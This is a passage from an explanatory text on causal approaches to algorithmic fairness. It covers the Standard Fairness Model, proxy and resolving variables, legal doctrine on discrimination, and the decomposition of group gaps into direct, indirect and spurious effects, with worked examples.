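Few analysts can justify every arrow in a dataset with dozens of variables. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose a template, the Standard Fairness Model, which needs only the sorting in step 2. It treats each group of variables as one point and allows these arrows:

- A ↔ Z
- A → M and A → Y
- Z → M and Z → Y
- M → Y

Z counts as a confounder here even if it does not cause A, because the two-headed arrow stands for any causes they share. Either Z or M may be empty. For Berkeley admissions, Z is empty and M is the choice of department. For the Broward County reoffending data, Z contains age and sex, and M contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) adds the prediction Ŷ as a separate point, so that the analyst can follow the same three routes into it: direct, through M, and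 through Z.

The template saves a good deal of argument. An analyst does not need to know whether juvenile offences affect the charge or only the later offence count, because the overall direct, indirect and spurious effects come out the same however the arrows run inside M or inside Z. (A spurious effect is the part of a gap that travels along backdoor paths.)

Grouping also hides differences between variables that matter for the labels. A court might accept prior convictions as a reason for a high risk score but reject juvenile offences, and a single label for M cannot separate the two. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that Plečko and Bareinboim's extended framework separates the variables in both groups, so that any one of them can count as a business necessity, the legal term for a requirement that serves a real business need. In the employer's case, the template merges the two paths that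 start from region, although a reader might permit the one that rewards schooling directly and forbid the one that runs through snobbish references.

The template also assumes that the only unrecorded cause linking the groups is the one between A and Z. If employers in one region wrote warmer references than those in the other, region would affect religion, schooling and M, and the employer's data would no longer fit the template.

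Analysts can disagree even about whether a variable belongs in Z or M. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a Z variable, one that the attribute does not affect. But in a crime-prediction example from Kusner and colleagues, segregated housing makes a person's neighbourhood depend on their race, so the same variable belongs in M. An analyst who puts it in Z treats an effect of race as a mere association before any discussion of fairness has begun.

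### How an attribute fixed at birth can have a backdoor path

An arrow pointing into race or sex can arise in at least three ways, even though nothing that happens during a person's life can cause the race or sex they were born with.

Ancestry gives the simplest example of a backdoor path. Parents' race affects their child's race, and it may also have affected the family's wealth through the jobs and houses available to the parents. If it did, the path race ← parents' race → family wealth → loan score is open. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that in the United States and many other Western countries, the race a child is born to is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood.

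Place of birth can do the same. China's one-child policy mainly affected cities and shifted the ratio of births there towards boys, so sex became associated with where a person grew up. Religion is often associated with region too, as in the employer's example.

The third source is how a dataset was put together. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women are determined. All the determined people apply to law school. Half of the other men also apply, but none of the other women do. Among applicants, all the women are determined but only two-thirds of the men are, even though sex did not affect anyone's determination. Application is a collider, with arrows from both sex and determination, and a dataset that contains only applicants conditions on it.

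Fawkes and colleagues challenge two assumptions made by most causal fairness models: that background factors are independent of one another, and that nothing points into the protected attribute A. Together these imply that the men in the data, had they been born female, would on average look exactly like the women in the data. Researchers normally rely on that property only in randomised trials. It is reasonable for birth sex in a whole population, since sex at birth is close to random, but not for law school applicants, because some of the men might never have applied had they been women.

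The assumption fails in some datasets. The Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, includes only people who meet fixed conditions, such as positive working hours and earnings above $100 a year. Women enter it at about 0.475 times the rate of men. If selection were harmless, a woman with any given record would have 0.475 times the chance of being included that she would have had as a man, so her chance would be at most 0.475. But a woman in the census who meets the conditions is certain to be included. Therefore, no model with independent background factors and no arrow into sex can give the right counterfactuals for these data.

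Fawkes and colleagues also describe a law-school applicant with a disability that halves the hours she can study. She is probably exceptional to have reached the application stage. A model that ignores selection would predict that she would have been an average applicant without the disability, so a predictor made "fair" on that basis would undervalue her.

An analyst who wants to leave out the link between A and the other background factors therefore needs to argue that the data cover everyone, that they are a random sample, or that the effects of selection cancel exactly. The last claim is hard to defend in practice.

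### Labelling variables instead of paths

Judging every path separately is tedious when there are many. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables instead, in one of two ways:

- A resolving variable is one that A affects in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows "unresolved discrimination" if a directed path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.
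- A proxy variable is one that A affects and that, in the analyst's view, should not influence the decision. A prediction shows "potential proxy discrimination" if a directed path from A reaches it through a proxy.

These labels come with opposite defaults. Under the sceptical view, every directed path is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, whereas under the benevolent view, every directed path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. For example, if nobody labels the employer's references (M), a sceptical analyst forbids A → M → Ŷ and a benevolent one permits it.

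With no resolving variables, the rule forbids every directed path from the attribute to the prediction, which is a causal counterpart of statistical parity. If the only resolving variable is the true outcome Y, the attribute may affect the prediction only through Y. This is a causal counterpart of equalised odds, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same chance of a given prediction whatever their group. Both versions cover only directed paths, so backdoor paths can still leave a gap between groups. The employer's schooling score, for example, passes both tests however the analyst labels schooling, because religion does not affect it.

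Potential proxy discrimination may not be actual discrimination, because paths can cancel. If a proxy P raises another input X by β for each unit, and the model is Ŷ = λ₁P + λ₂X, then raising P by one unit changes the prediction by λ₁ + λ₂β. Dropping P from the inputs still leaves an effect of λ₂β, while keeping it with the weight λ₁ = −λ₂β removes the effect. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore define a predictor as free of proxy discrimination if intervening to set P to any value gives the same distribution of predictions. When P affects no other input, leaving it out is enough.

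They also prove that one cannot generally tell from data alone whether an optimal predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving. Their proof uses two diagrams that can produce identical data. The attribute reaches the prediction only through the resolving variable in one diagram, but also by another route in the other. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which restates the proposal, describes marking the variables as a deliberate judgement call.

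### The department path at Berkeley

The Berkeley admissions case shows that people can agree on the diagram and still disagree about which paths are permitted. Earlier analysis attributed the 14-point gap in admission rates to women applying to more competitive departments, and after it adjusted for department, women's rate was slightly higher than men's. Later researchers have re-tested the data, but whether to permit the path through department does not depend on their results.

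Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs' experts propose a different model, where department has no effect on admission and the university adds 14 percentage points to a man's chance. Both models produce a 14-point gap, so distinguishing them takes other data, such as admissions records by department. If the plaintiffs were right, men would be admitted at a higher rate than women within each department, and arts and science would admit applicants of the same sex at the same rate.

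Such records cannot show whether the path sex → department → admission is fair. Kilbertus and colleagues treat department as a resolving variable, which permits the path. Chiappa and Isaac give reasons for and against permitting it. A college that judges applicants within the department they chose may reasonably say that it has met its own responsibilities. The same path could be unfair from society's point of view if overt or covert discouragement kept women out of some subjects. If the college cut places in the departments that women tended to choose, its own decision would be unfair, and the unfairness would lie on the arrow from department to admission.

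Whether the path is permitted therefore depends partly on who is being held to account. A court deciding whether an admissions tutor discriminated could permit the path, while a government asking why few women become engineers could forbid it.

Permitting a path also leaves open how large a gap it may carry. Suppose the university replaced its tutors with a model that admits anyone whose predicted chance of admission is at least half. With chances of 80% in science and 10% in arts, it would admit every science applicant and no arts applicant, which means 70% of men and 50% of women. The gap along the same permitted path would grow from 14 points to 20. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish weak from strong business necessity for this reason. Weak necessity permits only the disparity already present in the outcome, while strong necessity also permits what the cut-off adds. They argue that regulators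 should state which one they mean.

### Whether backdoor paths count as unfair

Researchers disagree more sharply about backdoor paths. Chiappa and Isaac consider these paths unproblematic, as when an employer hires on education alone and education also influences religion. Under their view, both paths that start from region would be permitted in the example of the imaginary employer, and a score based on schooling alone would be fair despite its gap of 0.4.

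The education example is persuasive largely because education is a good reason to hire someone. Suppose instead that region affects an applicant's accent, and the employer gives applicants with one accent lower scores for a job where accent doesn't matter. The diagram has the same shape, religion ← region → accent → score, and the employer still never considers religion, but most people would want the employer to justify the penalty. So the shape of the diagram cannot by itself make the education case acceptable.

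Kusner and colleagues also seem at first to allow schooling, because counterfactual fairness permits any input that A does not affect. But they note that if race is protected and mother's race is not, a lender could use mother's race and still satisfy counterfactual fairness. They attribute this problem to the list of protected attributes, which they say should normally include the causes of any attribute already on it.

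For the employer, this would add region to the list of protected attributes. Schooling then lies on a directed path from a protected attribute, and the schooling score fails. An applicant has a 0.75 chance of attending a selective school if raised in one region and 0.25 in the other, so changing their region changes the average score by 0.5. The result is stricter than Chiappa and Isaac's, but it requires the employer to know that region is a cause of religion and to have some way to measure region. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding earlier causes. Fawkes and colleagues observe that parents' race is associated with the same advantages and disadvantages as the child's, only one generation earlier.

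Plečko and Bareinboim consider this requirement too demanding to check in practice. Race is associated with age and sex in the Broward County data, and sex is associated with age and race in Adult. All four associations are statistically significant (p < 0.001), and neither dataset records a variable that could explain them. A model that allows no unrecorded shared causes cannot represent such data. They prefer to draw the two-headed arrow, acknowledge that its origin is unknown, and count the spurious effect as potential discrimination. Their example is redlining, where a lender shuts out minority groups by rejecting applicants based on location. The lender can defend the effect only by showing that using location is a business necessity.

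On this view the employer may use schooling if schooling really bears on the job. That is probably the most workable of the three positions, because it asks for a reason at the point where people disagree. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on which variables the employer manages to justify:

| Accepted as a business necessity | Paths the score must close | Result for the employer |
|---|---|---|
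| Neither | All three | Average scores should be equal |
| Schooling (Z) | A → M → Ŷ | A gap from region remains |
| References (M) | Both paths from region | A gap from references remains |
| Both | None | The whole 1.6-point gap stands |

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) compares these four choices on data. If neither set of variables is accepted, predictions should come close to statistical parity. If both are accepted, they should come close to predictive parity, under which people with the same prediction have the same outcome rate in every group. When the effects outside each accepted set were removed, the two intermediate choices fell between these extremes, although the spurious effect through Z was small in those data. The dispute between statistical and predictive parity can therefore be restated as a dispute about which variables a decision-maker may use.

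### Whether race or sex can be a cause at all

These labels all assume that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different. Some critics deny this. One practical objection is that nobody can assign race at random in a trial, and it is unclear what changing it for one person would involve. Kilbertus and colleagues respond by intervening on something concrete instead, such as a name, visual features or the language spoken at home. This is one reason they separate the attribute from its proxies.

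In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) describe a deeper objection, which they attribute to Issa Kohler-Hausmann, Lily Hu and others. If race is a social category, then names, neighbourhoods, schooling and the norms around them partly constitute race and are not simply its effects. A causal model requires that one variable can be changed without altering the mechanisms behind the others. But changing a person's race while keeping Howard University on their CV alters what that line signifies. On this view, an arrow between race and schooling would connect race to part of itself.

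Defenders of causal models have mostly replied by choosing a narrower cause. Some say discrimination depends on how other people perceive race, some say any one component of race may be the cause, and others say the cause is a signal of race. In the best-known experiment of this type, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Only the names varied, yet people usually describe the result as evidence of racial discrimination.

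Mossé and colleagues find these replies inadequate and propose using two models at different levels. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, both "because it is crimson" and "because it is red" are correct causal explanations. Red and crimson are not separate causes, and nobody could change the object from red to blue without changing its shade. In the same way, race belongs to a higher-level model and the features that constitute it belong to a lower-level one, with a stated mapping between them. Race causes worse treatment if changing race, by changing the features it maps to, changes the treatment.

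This answers the claim that causal models of race are incoherent, but the analyst still has to write the mapping, and people will dispute it. The mapping also determines whether an effect is labeled direct or indirect. Suppose an applicant's reference mentions that she ran a congregation's youth group. If the employer's auditor treats that as part of belonging to the religion, it goes into A and its effect on the score is direct. If the auditor treats it as something the religion led to, it goes into M and its effect is indirect, which the employer may be able to defend.

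The objection does not apply to the predictor itself. A predictor is a formula, and anyone with access to it can change an input and recompute the output. The uncertainty is in how an applicant's inputs would have differed if the protected attribute had been different, and working that out depends on the diagram and its assumptions.

### When the diagram itself is in doubt

There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible diagrams without cycles for ten variables. Data can rule out many of them but often cannot distinguish between the rest. For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent once B is known, so data on those three variables cannot distinguish them without further assumptions.

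*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a fairness audit depends on the choice of diagram. The analyst supplies only a few restrictions, such as "sex comes before education". An algorithm then searches many resampled versions of the dataset for diagrams that fit the data. The method fits equations to each diagram, computes each person's counterfactual under it, and reports the range of results.

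They tried it on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂, which were the classifier's only inputs. The audit asked what share of the people with unfavourable predictions would get favourable ones if A changed from 0 to 1. For a logistic regression, the answers were:

| Restriction on the diagram | Share who switch | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0–60% |
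| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 58% | 50–67% |
| A cannot affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0–7% |

Every row uses the same data and classifier, but forbidding a single arrow changes the finding from serious unfairness to almost none. The audit reports a fairly narrow range for both results. The range measures how much the results vary across the diagrams a restriction allows, not whether the restriction is true. An employer could therefore get a clean audit just by persuading the auditor to leave out one arrow.

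Valério and colleagues then audited classifiers trained on the Broward County data without race. Their restrictions placed race, age and sex before all other variables and forbade any link among those three. Of the defendants a logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, 26.5% (range 24.5% to 29.1%) would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black instead of white. On Adult, the audit found no clear discrimination without restrictions, but it found unfairness to women with high confidence once the analysts specified which variables came first.

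If the restrictions are correct, these results support the view that the classifiers treat race and sex unfairly. But the restrictions in the Broward County audit excluded a link between race and age that Plečko and Bareinboim's tests detected. The method also assumes no hidden variables, so it cannot represent an unrecorded shared cause such as the employer's region. It can account for uncertainty about which arrows belong in the diagram, but uncertainty about missing confounders requires other tools, which give bounds instead of a single answer.

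### What the law permits

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Plečko and Bareinboim match the first to the direct path A → Ŷ, and the second to indirect and spurious effects that business necessity does not cover. The match with disparate treatment is fairly close, since the Supreme Court said in a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination at work that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

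The match is not exact, because intention also matters. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) discusses the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based university admissions, which held that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". A university may use neutral criteria that correlate with race, but it may not choose them in order to exclude a racial group. An indirect path can therefore count as intentional discrimination if someone created it for that purpose.

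Fagan's example of a proxy is a bank whose model predicts loan defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. Once a statistician adds marital status, both variables lose all their predictive power, because they had predicted defaults only by indicating who was divorced. Under the federal credit rules that Fagan describes, a lender could use a variable with an unequal effect if it served a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not meet. An income requirement would probably pass if income predicted repayment.

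Whether a path is permitted therefore depends on the alternatives. The employer might defend the paths from region by showing that selective schooling predicts job performance. But that defence would weaken if a work-sample test predicted performance equally well with a smaller gap between groups. Fagan proposes a general rule of removing a proxy whenever this would not reduce accuracy, and letting lawmakers set caps for harder cases. The person bringing the claim generally has to find the better alternative, which is difficult without access to the data.

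The legal rules were changing in 2025. In April an executive order told US federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII, the federal employment statute, has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in high-stakes decisions, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and reduce bias but, as Ceccon and colleagues note, does not define how. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. A path labeled as permitted because the law allows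 it therefore needs a date on the label and a check against the law in force when the model is used.

Testing a model for bias usually requires data on the protected attribute, even if the model never uses it. The three sets of rules each made some allowance for such testing. US credit rules generally banned lenders from collecting protected attributes, but let them do so to test their own compliance. Colorado's 2024 law excluded self-testing from its definition of algorithmic discrimination. The AI Act, as adopted, let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only where other data would not be enough, and with safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards.

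Using the attribute in the model is legally riskier than using it to test the model. A model that sees A can sometimes cancel a bias in its other inputs, as with the music students whose first test was marked unfairly. But this correction adds a direct arrow from A to Ŷ, the path that receives the closest scrutiny under disparate treatment law.

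## Measuring how much of a gap travels along each path

After deciding which paths to permit, the employer still does not know how many points each path contributes. The two religious groups' average scores differ by 1.6 points, and the contributions of three open paths add up to that gap. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) shows how to split such a gap into a direct effect along A → Ŷ, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious effect along backdoor paths.

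Earlier causal measures left out the part of the gap that travels along backdoor paths. In one example, a company hires only people with a high level of education, and education also makes people less religious. In a simulation of 5,000 applicants, the company hired every non-believer and no believers. The total effect of religion, which a randomised trial would estimate, was close to zero (−0.014) because religion itself changed no decision. The spurious effect was −1, the whole gap.

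### Changing the attribute for one path at a time

An ordinary counterfactual changes A everywhere in the model. A nested counterfactual uses one value of A for part of the model and a different value for the rest. For example, suppose an applicant does not belong to the religion, and we want the score she would get if the employer scored her as a member but her past employers wrote the references they would write for a non-member. We first work out her references M with A = a₀, then compute her score with A = a₁ and those references. The result is Ŷ(a₁, M(a₀)). Below, Ŷ(a₁) is short for Ŷ(A←a₁), her score after changing A to a₁ everywhere.

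*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies nested counterfactuals to a reoffending score. Judges may treat defendants of one race more strictly for the same conduct, which lengthens their criminal records. The score may also depend on race when the records are the same. The nested counterfactual changes race in the score but keeps the record the defendant would have had without that change.

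If a person has A = a₀, then M(a₀) is their actual record, so anyone who can run the predictor can compute Ŷ(a₁, M(a₀)). M(a₁) is harder to find, because nobody sees the references a non-member would have received as a member.

Zhang and Bareinboim's three effects are differences between averages of this kind. The direct and indirect effects average over a group a, which can be either group.

DE(a₀→a₁ | a) = E[Ŷ(a₁, M(a₀)) | A = a] − E[Ŷ(a₀) | A = a]

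IE(a₀→a₁ | a) = E[Ŷ(a₀, M(a₁)) | A = a] − E[Ŷ(a₀) | A = a]

SE(a₀→a₁) = E[Ŷ(a₀) | A = a₁] − E[Ŷ(a₀) | A = a₀]

The direct effect (DE) measures how the score changes when A's value in it changes and the mediators stay the same. The indirect effect (IE) measures how the score changes when the mediators change and A's value in it stays the same. The spurious effect (SE) compares the two groups after giving everyone the same value of A, so any remaining difference comes from something A did not cause, such as schooling.

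If the diagram has no direct path, the direct effect is zero, and the same holds for the other two effects and their paths. But an effect of zero doesn't prove that the path is missing. Suppose the employer added half a point to the scores of members from selective schools and took half a point from other members. Half of all applicants went to a selective school, so the average direct effect over all applicants would be zero. Only 30% of non-members went to one, so the average over non-members would be 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.2. Averaging over one group can therefore reveal an effect that cancels out in the whole population. Averaging separately over people with the same schooling would reveal the full effects, +0.5 for selective schools and −0.5 for the others.

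### Splitting the gap

Let a₀ = 0 stand for non-members and a₁ = 1 for members. Four averages form a sequence from one group's score to the other's, each differing from the one before it in a single respect.

| Average | Formula | Employer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members' actual scores | E[Ŷ given a₀] | 0.45 |
| Non-members, with A changed in the score only | E[Ŷ(a₁, M(a₀)) given a₀] | 0.45 |
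| Non-members, with A changed everywhere | E[Ŷ(a₁) given a₀] | 1.45 |
| Members' actual scores | E[Ŷ given a₁] | 2.05 |

Changing A only in the score has no effect, because the employer does not use religion. Changing it everywhere raises non-members' references by 2 points, which adds 1.0 to their score. Non-members treated in every way as members would still score 0.6 below actual members, because 70% of members attended a selective school, compared with 30% of non-members. The 1.6-point gap is therefore 0 direct, 1.0 frontdoor and 0.6 backdoor.

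Zhang and Bareinboim write the same split as

total gap = DE(a₀→a₁ | a₀) − IE(a₁→a₀ | a₀) − SE(a₁→a₀)

To prove it, write out each effect:

DE(a₀→a₁ | a₀) = E[Ŷ(a₁, M(a₀)) | a₀] − E[Ŷ | a₀]

IE(a₁→a₀ | a₀) = E[Ŷ(a₁, M(a₀)) | a₀] − E[Ŷ(a₁) | a₀]

SE(a₁→a₀) = E[Ŷ(a₁) | a₀] − E[Ŷ | a₁]

Subtracting IE and SE from DE cancels both counterfactual averages and leaves E[Ŷ | a₁] − E[Ŷ | a₀], which is the gap. The proof does not require linear equations or any particular distribution.

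The minus signs are there because the indirect and spurious effects run backwards, from a₁ to a₀. For the employer they are −1.0 and −0.6, so the gap is 0 + 1.0 + 0.6. Measuring the indirect effect forwards and adding it would seem simpler, but it fails when A changes how much the mediators count. Suppose the employer did use religion, and gave members an extra quarter of a point for each point of their references:

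Ŷ = 0.5M + Z + 0.25 × A × M

Non-members' references average 0.3, so their direct effect is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Their forward indirect effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, because the formula still scores them as non-members. These effects add up to 1.075, but changing A everywhere raises their average score by 1.575. The remaining 0.5 arises only when the formula and the references change together. The backward indirect effect includes it, because that effect is calculated with the members' formula, in which each reference point adds 0.75 to the score. The backward effect is −1.5, and subtracting it from the direct effect gives 0.075 + 1.5 = 1.575. With linear equations and no such interaction, the forward and backward effects differ only in sign, and the gap is the sum of the separate effects.

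The split can also depend on which group the calculation starts from. Zhang and Bareinboim give a second version that starts from the group with A = a₁. Suppose the employer's score were M × Z, so that references counted only for people from selective schools. Non-members would average 0.3 and members 2.1, a gap of 1.8.

| Starting group | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 0.6 | 1.2 |
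| Members | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Both rows are correct. They differ because membership adds two points for anyone from a selective school and nothing for anyone else, and more members than non-members went to a selective school. An employer that had to justify only the indirect part would prefer the first row, so an audit should state which group it starts from or report both rows.

### Gaps that hide their parts

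Models that produce the same gap can divide it differently between paths. In the imagined lawsuit over Berkeley admissions, all 14 points travel along the indirect path through department in the university's model, but along the direct path in the plaintiffs' model.

Effects can also cancel. In another simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the direct and indirect effects were each about −0.8, but the gap between groups was only 0.009 because the formula subtracts the indirect effect. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small table of candidates in which women face a direct effect of −1/6, no indirect effect and a spurious effect of 1/6 in their favour.

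The parts also suggest where a change would matter most. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a yes-or-no decision with a gap of 0.352 and subtracted each part separately. Subtracting the direct effect left 0.277, subtracting the indirect effect left 0.306, and subtracting the spurious effect left 0.121. Subtraction gives only a first estimate in a model with interactions, because closing one path can change how much the others contribute.

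### Computing the effects from records

Researchers call a causal quantity identified if the available data determine it under stated assumptions. The two groups' actual averages need no assumptions, but the counterfactual averages between them do. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that all three effects are identified under the Standard Fairness Model, in which the only unrecorded causes that variables share are those linking A and Z:

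DE(a₀→a₁ | a) = Σ (E[Ŷ | a₁, m, z] − E[Ŷ | a₀, m, z]) × P(m | a₀, z) × P(z | a)

IE(a₀→a₁ | a) = Σ E[Ŷ | a₀, m, z] × (P(m | a₁, z) − P(m | a₀, z)) × P(z | a)

SE(a₀→a₁) = Σ E[Ŷ | a₀, m, z] × P(m | a₀, z) × (P(z | a₁) − P(z | a₀))

Each sum runs over every combination of m and z. The direct effect comes from changing A where it enters the score, the indirect effect from changing A where it enters the mediators, and the spurious effect from changing the mix of confounders. Swapping a₀ and a₁ gives the backward versions.

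The employer meets the condition without recording region because region affects the score only through schooling, which the employer records. If region also affected references directly, the formulas would give wrong answers.

To apply the formulas, an auditor does not have to model the whole distribution of references. For the split that starts from non-members, two fitted models are enough:

1. Compute the average score of each group, 0.45 and 2.05.
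2. Using members only, fit a model that predicts the score from M and Z. Apply it to each non-member's own M and Z and average the results. The fitted model is 0.5M + Z, and the average is 0.45.
3. Using members only, fit a model that predicts the score from Z alone. Apply it to each non-member's Z and average the results. The fitted model is 1 + 1.5Z, and the average is 1.45.
4. Subtract each average from the next in the order 0.45, 0.45, 1.45, 2.05.
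5. Bootstrap the intervals: draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and repeat steps 1 to 4. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each effect gives its interval.

Step 2 averages over non-members' actual M and Z. Step 3 averages over their actual Z and over the references that members with the same schooling receive, which stand in for the references non-members would have received as members.

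Step 2 needs some members whose references are as weak as a typical non-member's, because otherwise the fitted model has to extrapolate. An auditor with access to the predictor can avoid this by running it on the non-members' records with A changed. The bootstrap interval covers only sampling variation, not errors in the diagram.

For a predictor that does not use A, the direct effect should be zero apart from fitting error. A clearly non-zero value usually means that the diagram is missing an input. Suppose the employer never told the auditor about the references. With only religion, schooling and scores, the auditor would find that members score 1 + 1.5Z and non-members 1.5Z. The direct effect would come out as 1.0 and the indirect effect as 0, even though the employer does not use religion. Before accusing the employer of using religion, the auditor should ask for the full list of inputs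 and check that the fitted model is flexible enough to match the predictor.

### Multiplying along a path

When the equations are linear, the gap can be split among individual paths. The method comes from path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s. A path's contribution is the product of the coefficients along it. For a backdoor path, the difference in average Z between the groups, which is 0.4 for the employer, replaces the part between A and Z.

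| Path | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A → M → Ŷ | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A ← U → Z → Ŷ | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |
| A ← U → Z → M → Ŷ | 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the employer can justify rewarding schooling itself, but not the references of people who attended selective schools or the effect of religion on references, 1.2 of the 1.6 points remain unjustified.

A single indirect effect is often too coarse. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* points out that it does not separate fair indirect paths from unfair ones. A path-specific effect separates the two by measuring the change in the average prediction when A changes from a₀ to a₁ along chosen directed paths and stays at a₀ along all the others.

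Suppose the employer adds an interview. M₁ is the reference rating, as before, and M₂ is a mark from an interviewer who has read the references:

- M₁ = 2A + Z + noise
- M₂ = 0.4A + 0.4M₁ + 0.2Z + noise
- Ŷ = 0.2M₁ + 0.5M₂ + Z

The group averages are still 0.45 and 2.05, and the frontdoor part is still 1.0, but three paths now share it:

| Path | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A → M₁ → Ŷ | 2 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
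| A → M₂ → Ŷ | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A → M₁ → M₂ → Ŷ | 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the employer accepts the references as honest reports of past work but objects to interviewers marking members higher for the same references, the forbidden effect is 0.2. If it also objects to interviewers being influenced by references that the score already counts, the effect is 0.6.

### The recanting witness

Without linear equations, it may be impossible to separate A → M₁ → Ŷ from A → M₁ → M₂ → Ŷ, however much data the auditor has. To isolate A → M₁ → Ŷ, the auditor must compute the score using both the references an applicant would have as a member, M₁(a₁), and an interview mark based on the references the same applicant would have as a non-member, M₁(a₀). The result can depend on how M₁(a₁) and M₁(a₀) are related within one person, which the data can't show because each applicant has only one of them.

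An extreme example with yes-or-no variables shows what can go wrong. Let M₁ be 1 for a good reference and 0 for a poor one. The interviewer copies the reference, so M₂ = M₁. The score is 1 if the reference and the interview mark agree, and 0 otherwise. Half of the members have good references, and so do half of the non-members. At least two models fit these facts:

- Religion has no effect on anyone's reference.
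- Religion reverses everyone's reference. Each person with a good reference would have had a poor one in the other group, and each person with a poor reference a good one.

Even a trial that assigned religion at random could not distinguish these models, because half the people in each arm would have good references under both models. But the effect along A → M₁ → Ŷ differs. If religion has no effect on references, M₁(a₁) always agrees with an interview mark based on M₁(a₀), so the score stays at 1 and the effect is 0. If religion reverses references, the two never agree, so the score falls from 1 to 0 for everyone and the effect is −1.

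Researchers call M₁ a recanting witness because it is like a witness who gives the score one account of A and then retracts it for the interviewer. A recanting witness is a variable that A affects and that has one route to the prediction among the chosen paths and another outside them. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved in 2005 that, when no variables share unrecorded causes, only a recanting witness prevents data from determining a path-specific effect.

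The linear interview example has the same pattern, but the auditor can still compute the 0.4. In a linear model the average score depends only on the average of each input, and the data give the averages of M₁(a₁) and M₁(a₀) separately. Without assuming linearity, the auditor could not compute the 0.4 from the records.

Auditors who don't want to assume linearity can still measure coarser effects. The combined effect of all paths that begin with A → M₁ is identified because it uses a single version of the references. In the interview example, it is 0.8. The effect along A → M₂ → Ŷ, which is 0.2, is also identified. The Standard Fairness Model avoids the problem by treating all the mediators as one group.

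### Dividing the backdoor part among several confounders

The spurious effect also has to be divided among the confounders when only some of them are acceptable. For example, a lender might defend differences due to income but not those due to neighbourhood. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) gives a method that does not require linear equations.

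They start from one group and compare its average outcome with the average if everyone had that group's value of A:

E[Y | A = a] − E[Y(a)]

For the employer's score, the difference is 2.05 − 1.75 = 0.3 for members and 0.45 − 0.75 = −0.3 for non-members. The whole gap equals the total effect of A across all applicants, plus the difference for members, minus the difference for non-members, which is 1.0 + 0.3 − (−0.3) = 1.6. In nonlinear models, this split may differ from the one that starts from a single group.

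The difference arises because people with A = a have an unusual mix of confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim remove what is unusual about one confounder at a time. They list the confounders in causal order, Z₁ to Zₖ, so that none affects an earlier one, and compute the average with the first i of them reset to their distribution in the whole population:

Σ E[Y | a, z] × P(zᵢ₊₁, …, zₖ | z₁, …, zᵢ, a) × P(z₁, …, zᵢ)

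Each confounder's share is the amount by which the average changes when that confounder is reset in turn. The formula gives E[Y | A = a] with no confounders reset and E[Y(a)] with all of them reset, so the shares add up to the difference between these two values.

In one of their examples there are two confounders, each equal to 0 or 1:

- Z₁ = 1 with probability 0.5
- Z₂ = 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × Z₁
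- A = 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × Z₁ + 0.2 × Z₂
- Y = A + Z₁ + Z₂

Each confounder equals 1 for 50% of the population and for 62% of people with A = 1. The average Y among people with A = 1 is therefore 1 + 0.62 + 0.62 = 2.24, compared with 2 if everyone had A set to 1. Resetting Z₁ lowers the average to 2.10, so Z₁ accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.24 gap and Z₂ for about 0.10. The confounders are equally associated with A and count equally towards Y, but Z₁ has the larger share because it also accounts for part of the higher rate of Z₂ = 1 among people with A = 1.

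The causal order matters because the data include Z₂ but not the background factor behind it. Resetting Z₂ first would require keeping that factor at normal levels while letting the influence of Z₁ through, but the recorded values of Z₂ combine the two. If neither confounder affects the other, both orders are valid, but the shares may differ, so an auditor should report which order they used.

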